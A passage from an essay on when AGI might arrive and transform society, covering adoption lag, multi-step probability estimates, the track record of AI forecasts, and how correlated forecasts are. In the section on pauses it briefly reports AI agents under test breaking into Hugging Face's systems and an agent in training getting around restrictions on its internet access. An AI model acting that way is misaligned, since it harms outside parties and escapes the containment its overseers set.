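- **Methods.** Researchers develop something like a language model, but they tend to crowd into the same few ideas.
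- **Products.** A company builds an application. A system that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell, and the last few problems can take the longest. Self-driving cars took decades.
- **Early adoption.** People start using the product, but need time to learn what it is good for and when it is safe.
- **Adaptation.** Organisations rearrange their work, and laws and norms change.

Success at the first stage can be a poor guide to the last. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will keep growing for decades. The reason is apparently not that anyone has found a task at which radiologists outperform AI.

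The two researchers also distinguish access from use. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. At one percentage point a year, it would take until 2062 to reach half. (Those figures are from before the models of 2025 and 2026, and the pace has probably changed.)

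Their view is compatible with continued AI progress. They say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because a better model wouldn't change a hospital's liability rules or modernise air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 because it depends on choices people have yet to make. The theory is therefore difficult to test with news about AI capabilities, and a fairer test is how quickly adoption produces large effects.

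*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore be continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right. Electric motors in 1905 could not plan the new factories needed to make good use of them, and slow adoption of today's chatbots doesn't show that AI able to reorganise a company would spread at the same rate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this may be starting.

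### Alexander's estimates

Scott Alexander gives numbers for a faster transition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long several later developments would take, counting from AGI:

| | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
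|---|---|---|---|
| AI does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He bases his estimate of ten years for adoption on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC on nearly every measure he considers, including revenue. He calls this a naive estimate and jokes that he chose it partly to limit criticism from economists.

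He thinks the lag could be shorter mainly because a company adopting computers had to find an IT department, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could do that work itself and even train the staff. Regulation is his main reason for thinking the lag could be longer, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a lag of more than ten years. However, he notes that regulation has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

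Because the median wait for superhuman AI is four years and the median wait for adoption is ten, Alexander expects AI to surpass human geniuses before ordinary AGI is fully adopted. Superhuman AI could then speed up the adoption of AGI. The adoption lag for electricity does not include this effect, because dynamos did not become more intelligent while factories were installing them.

Even so, his figures don't concentrate social change in the window. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and economic output rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s. If AGI were certain to arrive in mid-2029, and his probabilities for the adoption lag were spread evenly between the points he gives, AI would have about a 20% chance of reaching half of knowledge work in 2032–2036, about a 20% chance of reaching it earlier,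 and about a 60% chance of reaching it later.

### What adoption had changed by 2026

People and companies have taken up AI quickly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of Americans said they used generative AI in May 2026, at work or at home. Businesses lag behind individuals. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. If that pace of half a percentage point a month continued, half of firms would use AI by early 2031.

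Larger companies are adopting AI agents faster, but reports of an effect on profit have not become more common. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence of fast adoption, because customers presumably use what they pay for. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Their combined revenue is a little over 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% in 2028 and 10% around the end of 2030, and the lag between capability and social change would be very short. Few industries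 this large have grown that fast for long.

AI's effect on productivity is clearest for single tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, with smaller gains where work requires deeper reasoning. Narayanan estimates a much smaller gain for the whole economy, of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity. This is the gain if AI makes people 25% more productive during the 0.5–3.5% of hours in which they use it.

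In a study of programmers that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still had to review the code, decide what to release and find users for it, so those jobs became the bottleneck.

Employment has changed less than hopes or fears about AI suggest. A third of organisations in the AI Index expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but large job losses had not appeared in overall employment data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds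 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

These data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account so far, but they also fit a short lag between capability and adoption that has barely begun. No AI of 2025 could do most office work, so nobody could have measured how long companies take to adopt one that can. The data do support a narrower finding, that when AI speeds up one part of a job, the gain to the whole job is much smaller. That will remain true until AI can do most of the other parts too.

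### From automated tasks to economic growth

Epoch AI built its GATE model (2025) to connect AI capability with economic growth in a single calculation. The first part estimates how AI improves as companies invest in computing power and algorithms. The second uses that improvement to estimate the rising share of tasks that AI can do. The third models economic growth, with automation raising output and some of the extra output going into more computing power. Users can change the inputs, so GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

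A much simpler calculation shows why growth might come late in such a process. Suppose that producing anything requires every task in fixed proportions, that AI does a share s of the tasks at almost no cost, and that people move to the tasks that remain. Output per worker is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s).

Automating half of all tasks doubles output. Automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% by a hundred. If the share rose from 50% to 90% over ten years, output per worker would grow fivefold, or about 17% a year. Automating the first half of tasks could therefore cause little social disruption, especially if it took decades, while automating the last tenth would cause far more.

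In GATE, investing very quickly is costly, which slows the build-up of equipment. Retraining staff, settling who is liable for a mistake and rewriting a licensing law are different kinds of delay. They can limit the share of tasks that companies hand to AI even when AI could do a large share. In the simple formula, s has to be the share that companies actually hand over. If AI could do 90% of tasks but companies let it do 30%, output per worker would rise by about 43%, rather than tenfold.

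### Ten steps to 0.4%

The most pessimistic detailed estimate of how soon AI could do most human work accounts for both technical and social obstacles. It comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave AGI roughly a 10–45% chance by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They interpreted the contest's definition of AGI as AI that, by 2043, already does nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at scale and at human cost or less.

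They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability on the assumption that the steps before it had succeeded:

| | Step | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| | AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| **Hardware** | Running AI costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| | Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
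| | Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| **Politics and society** | Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| | AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising one | 90% |
| | Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| | Pandemics don't | 90% |
| | Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The software steps multiply to 24%, the hardware steps to 4.4% and the political and social steps to 38%. The product of all ten is 0.24 × 0.044 × 0.38 ≈ 0.4%. The hardware steps lower the estimate most. With no risk of war, regulation or other derailment, it would still be only about 1%.

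A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many required steps will be low even if each step is likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each, for example, have a combined probability of 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and ask whether their own list of steps is fair.

One common objection is that the steps are correlated, since whatever makes one of them succeed probably helps the others. Suppose there are five steps, and that AI research turns out to be either easy or hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, 10%. Each step taken alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the true chance that all five succeed is

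0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

Multiplying is still correct if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. In this example, the second step has an 82% chance once the first has succeeded, and the later ones about 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they made such adjustments. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, but would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. So the dispute is about whether they adjusted enough. Their 60% chance for robots looks low for a world that already has AI able to learn any job faster than a person, though robots also have to be built.

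Another objection is that some steps have alternatives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they described the steps generally enough to cover any likely route. That is mostly true for their demanding definition, but AI that did all office work and no manual work would transform the economy without robots. Removing the robot step raises the estimate only to 0.7%.

The 16% for running costs is the most important number and the weakest. It rests on an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate, which Davidson used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. With Carlsmith's median, there would already have been no gap.

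Events have since tested parts of the list:

- **Running costs.** Redwood Research's finding that AI completes software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost counts against the 16%. However, it covers only tasks that AI can already do.
- **Learning.** Reinforcement learning on many parallel attempts is one way around the slow, step-by-step learning that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, at least where a program can check the answers.
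- **Chips and electricity.** Available computing power has roughly tripled each year. Whether production can grow enough for AI to do most of the world's work remains open.
- **Derailment.** No war, pandemic or depression stopped AI progress in the first three years. That is weak evidence about the next 17. If the 70% for war was spread evenly over 20 years, surviving three of them raises it only to 74%.

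Robots have had no comparable test. Raising the probabilities for running costs, learning and chip production to 80% each would lift Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's total from 0.4% to about 7%, so their estimate was probably far too low, but a low probability is still defensible. The event they considered is close to the full automation of labour, for which AI researchers' median date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 one. The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will first exist, and better evidence against a completed transformation of work by 2036, seven years before the estimate's deadline.

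### Pauses and political delay

Governments and companies can also delay AI on purpose, and companies began doing so in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

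OpenAI stopped more of its work in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards and set no date. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release lengthens the adoption lag but doesn't change the date of the capability, because the model already exists.

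The pauses with a known length were far too short to matter for a forecast of the 2030s. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling, which at most reduces a model's time horizon from 16 hours to 15. Delaying a capability from 2029 to 2032 would take a three-year halt, 78 times as long, and other companies would have to stop too. A permanent slowdown could have the same effect, but counting from late 2026, progress would have to run at about half its expected speed to push a mid-2029 date to the start of 2032.

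Some industry leaders have asked for longer-lasting measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and audits.

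An international pause would need more than US support. Alexander gives a 15% chance that, if the United States wanted a pause and approached China, negotiations would produce a well-designed one acceptable to both. The overall chance of such a pause must be lower, unless a disaster changes the politics. He thinks it as likely as not that, before AI becomes impossible to stop, an AI-related disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID did.

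Such a shock could come with hardly any adoption lag. Kapoor and Narayanan expect economic effects to take decades, but they note that attackers can use AI to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. By the end of September, the July break-in at Hugging Face had contributed to training pauses, a Senate inquiry and a public argument about slowing the whole industry, while unemployment and growth looked much as they had before. AI could therefore cause a political turning point years before the economic one. If the capability comes before 2030, the political turning point may well be over before the 2032–2036 window opens.

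## How accurate AI forecasts have been

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

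Just over a third of the dates (34 of 95) were 16 to 25 years away when the forecaster gave them. This fitted an old suspicion that AI forecasters choose dates close enough to make their work sound important but too distant for anyone to check during their careers. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Their dates had been about as far off when given as those in the newer predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected the newer ones contained the same errors.

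They found little support for another suspicion, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded how each person arrived at a date, including whether it relied on "expert authority". The same person could therefore count as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another, as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec both did.

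Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' field:

| | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away, but it is weaker than the original result because the same 36% of predictions is now spread over a range 50% wider. The preference is also strongest among people who work on AGI or write about the future for a living, and few people choose those careers if they expect AGI to take a century.

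AI Impacts cleaned the data further by removing duplicates and survey summaries, which left 65 predictions. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median prediction implied that human-level AI was still unlikely in 2033 but likely by 2037. Those years almost match the 2032–2036 window, and most of the predictions were more than a decade old by 2026.

The combined median in the 2030s is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends largely on when people made the predictions. Predictions made before 2000 have a median of 2024, and later ones have a median of 2042. In both periods, the typical forecaster looked about 30 years ahead. A similar collection compiled 20 years earlier would probably have had a median in the 2010s.

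All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. If each had an even chance of doing so, this would happen only (1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6% of the time. But public predictions don't represent the whole field. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts found that surveys generally give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting forecasts are keener to publish them.

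Forecasters used to keep predicting AI about the same number of years away, but recent forecasts have moved closer. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. That is a drop of 27 years, compared with the eight expected if researchers had kept to the same date. Today's forecasts for 2032–2036 are only 6 to 10 years ahead, too close to fit the older pattern, so the failure of those earlier forecasts is weak evidence against them.

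### Accuracy at ten years or more

Forecasts in other fields might show how well people predict events a decade or more away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found very little he could use.

Many forecasts were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 counts. By contrast, a 1972 prediction that the atmosphere would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 is easy to check (the true figure was about 370).

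Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and hardly any study compared their accuracy with that of a simple method, such as extending the previous trend. Without such a comparison, a high success rate could mean only that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on the long-range forecasts in a large 2013 review of technology forecasting, but it was also hard to learn from. Both studies compared the forecasts with random guesses, and he found neither comparison convincing.

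Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) later provided better evidence in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked 47 forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

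The study graded them with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A useful comparison is someone who knows in advance how often such events will happen overall, but can't tell one country from another, and so gives every country the same probability:

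| | Brier score | Same probability for all | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Forecasting up to 25 years ahead was therefore possible, and expertise helped a lot on nuclear weapons but not at all on borders. As the forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. The samples were tiny, with 15 nuclear specialists in total and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) that changed their nuclear status.

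Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. AGI is harder to forecast because there are no earlier cases. Outsiders can see data centres, much as they could see nuclear reactors, but nobody knows what it takes to build AGI, whereas nuclear specialists knew what a bomb required.

The study also describes people's tendency to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year should give 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, but might well answer 20%. In AI surveys, this error could make the probabilities for the 2030s too low, even among people who had the yearly chance right.

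### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

Forecasts of AI benchmarks come due much sooner. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chance that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

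| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results in the table depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all of them, which makes them closer to one large surprise than to four. The results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', but only if the four are treated as independent.

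The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected. The forecasters underestimated fast-improving software but overestimated progress that depended on building physical equipment, so their errors weren't simply due to caution about new technology.

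Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither beat a program that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend. This gives some support to forecasts based on METR's time horizons, at least for the next few years. The support is limited because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, where extending a trend works well.

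A newer set of forecasts comes from the institute's standing expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened by October 2026:

| | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
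| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

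Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, although most of the panel forecast even lower scores. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. But his forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 still looked about right.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The odds of solving a problem are a better measure. They are about 0.47 to 1 at a score of 32% and 16 to 1 at 94%, so his forecast missed by about five doublings of the odds.

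Some of that gap may not be AI progress. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An AI can lose points on a faulty problem for giving the right answer, so scores on the old and new versions are not fully comparable. But the corrections could hardly account for a difference of 62 percentage points.

### The open mathematics problem

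The largest apparent miss concerns mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

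Mathematicians had not formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof when Todd wrote on 24 October 2026, and he thought validation might take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, so the forecast would probably still look far too late if the proof failed. However, the forecast is only a likely miss until outside mathematicians have checked the work.

The researchers' median was 2054, but if they were as uncertain about this question, in relative terms, as about HLMI in the 2023 survey, they would have given about a 2% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict it. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

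The same survey's median for HLMI was 2042, so researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 12 years before solving a famous open problem. The two forecasts are logically consistent, because human mathematicians have failed at these problems too. But AI has apparently solved such a problem already, while still being unable to do many ordinary jobs. Researchers misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive as well as the speed, so a surprise in mathematics doesn't show how far to move the forecasts for other abilities.

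### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

The leaders of AI companies have mostly expected advances sooner than they came. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September. Four of the five had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon outperform radiologists.
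- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth forecast, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet that it would, which shows that he thought it more likely than his opponent did, but not that he expected it.

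These results deserve little weight. The site names no authors, uses AI models to check its verdicts and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Some of the predictions it counts as failures may also have only been early. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so Amodei's prediction looks early by perhaps a year for his own company. It may still be far from true for the whole industry.

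The scenario *AI 2027* gave many more details that people could check. Its authors judged that events had moved at about three quarters of the scenario's pace, while Todd puts the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

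If progress ran at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after it came out, would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Progress would have to average about 41% of the scenario's pace to delay them until the start of 2032. The scenario can therefore be considerably too fast and still point to dates before the 2032–2036 window.

However, progress in the scenario accelerates sharply in 2027, as AI increasingly does the research itself. The grading covers only the slower period before that. Progress at three quarters of the predicted pace during that period doesn't show that the acceleration will happen, and the grading was also a self-assessment.

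### Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasters have predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities. Most expected no large change in output or employment by 2026, and there has been none. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

A Metaculus tournament shows the same split over an earlier period. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall the forecasts leaned neither way, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

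| What people forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | too low |
| Computing power | too high |
| Number of AI papers | too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Prieto warns against reading too much into this. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of GPT-4. AI companies have grown enormously since then, and forecasts of their revenue have been too low.

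Revenue is an exception because companies can pay for an AI service within days of its release, so revenue follows capability closely. Employment changes only after organisations have reorganised their work. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed because of this delay. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17%, from about 30,700 to 36,000, while AI got better at reading scans.

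The two kinds of error can cancel out in a forecast of social change. If AI's abilities arrive three years earlier than expected but society takes three years longer to respond, the change still happens on the predicted date. People who predicted no large economic effects by 2026 may have been right for this reason, and they could still be wrong about 2034.

### What the record implies for 2032–2036

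The simplest way to use this record is to adjust forecasts for past errors. If progress towards HLMI is twice as fast as researchers expected in December 2024, as it has been on some benchmarks, the 18 years until their median date would shrink to nine, which gives late 2033. Company leaders' forecasts would move later. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, roughly two years ahead. Tripling that interval, the worst case under Todd's rule, gives early 2031.

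The first correction gives a date inside the 2032–2036 window and the second gives one just before it, but neither is reliable. Both depend on errors growing in proportion to the length of the forecast, from one or two years to 10 or 20, and nobody has tested whether that holds for AI. Benchmarks also measure what AI companies are working hardest to improve, whereas HLMI includes physical tasks. The tournament's forecasters were much too optimistic about physical technologies, so correcting the robotics part of HLMI might move the date later instead.

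Recent accuracy is also a poor guide to whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. The long-term questions were about catastrophes, not the date of AGI, but they required the kind of long-range judgement that one might expect to be better in people with a good short-range record.

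Large misses are a reason to give forecasts wider ranges. When the Metaculus forecasts that Prieto studied were too optimistic, the true value was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A well-calibrated forecaster would have had four times as many outcomes in the higher range as in the lower one. The outcomes of two of Todd's five graded forecasts also fell outside his stated intervals. These are small samples, but they suggest that people who forecast AI tend to be overconfident.

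For the hypothetical forecaster with a median of 2034, increasing σ from 1 to 1.5 would reduce the probability of transformative AI arriving in 2032–2036 from 27% to about 18%.

None of this tests AGI forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. AGI does not exist yet, so every forecast whose date has passed is necessarily wrong, and the failure of a forecast for 1988 is no evidence about a forecast for 2034. Even the arrival of AGI would be only limited evidence of forecasting skill, because it will happen at most once and a forecaster who named the right year could have been lucky.

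The next scheduled test is the tournament's 2030 question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, the ratio of the two probabilities. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99/0.91), and the two groups' records on AGI will still be almost level when the 2032–2036 window opens.

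## How much agreement between forecasts proves

No forecaster has a record of predicting AGI, so people who favour the early to mid 2030s often point to how many forecasts fall in that period. Sarma and colleagues give the best version of this argument. Surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think a consistent shift across independent methods makes the evidence stronger.

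Agreement between forecasts is much stronger evidence if their methods are independent. Suppose each method is twice as likely to give an early date if AGI is coming early than if it isn't. One early date then doubles the odds of early AGI, and three independent ones multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end at 67% (2 to 1). If all three methods rely on the same data, the second and third add no evidence, and the same person should end at 33% (1 to 2).

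Some of the shift has separate origins. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024, three months before METR introduced time horizons, so METR's trend can't explain why the researchers' median had moved from 2060 to 2042. Cotra's 2022 revision also predates METR's trend. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably moved most of these forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, but the specific dates as a weak one. If one forecast moves from 2060 to 2042 and another from 2030 to 2027, both have moved earlier, but neither supports a date in 2032–2036.

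### Where the forecasts overlap

Many of the forecasts in earlier sections share a source:

| Shared source | Forecasts that use it |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | the AI Futures Project's model, Redwood Research's 2025 estimate |
| Epoch AI's data on computing power and algorithms | the reruns of Davidson's model, Alexander's correction of Cotra's |
| Cotra's 2020 report | both of Davidson's reports, Karnofsky's 2021 estimate |
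| Other people's published dates | 80,000 Hours' review, RAND's report |

A revision by one organisation can therefore change several forecasts at once. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time, partly because METR had released a new, faster version of its trend. Any error in that version would have affected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, as well as those of anyone who relied on either of them.

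In December 2025 the two men's forecasts were far apart. By November 2026 they agreed on 2027, largely because both had read the same METR report on Anthropic, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

Some of the same people also make, review and advise on these forecasts. Cotra wrote the 2020 model and now works at METR. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, judged how well Cotra's model had held up and published his own dates. Todd reviews other people's forecasts and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback, which probably improved their report but makes it a less independent check. They also cite an "independent" European assessment that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published both reports, and Sarma and colleagues say the assessment reviewed the same evidence.

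They warn in their report that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that the field has few independent models. They also advise against averaging forecasts as if each were a separate data point.

People can share data and still disagree, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The median AGI forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050, in a survey that also included questions about METR's time horizons. The forecasts are partly independent, and how much their agreement proves depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

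### What eight forecasts are worth

Let each forecast have an error with variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two forecasts. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent forecasts, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. A correlated group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

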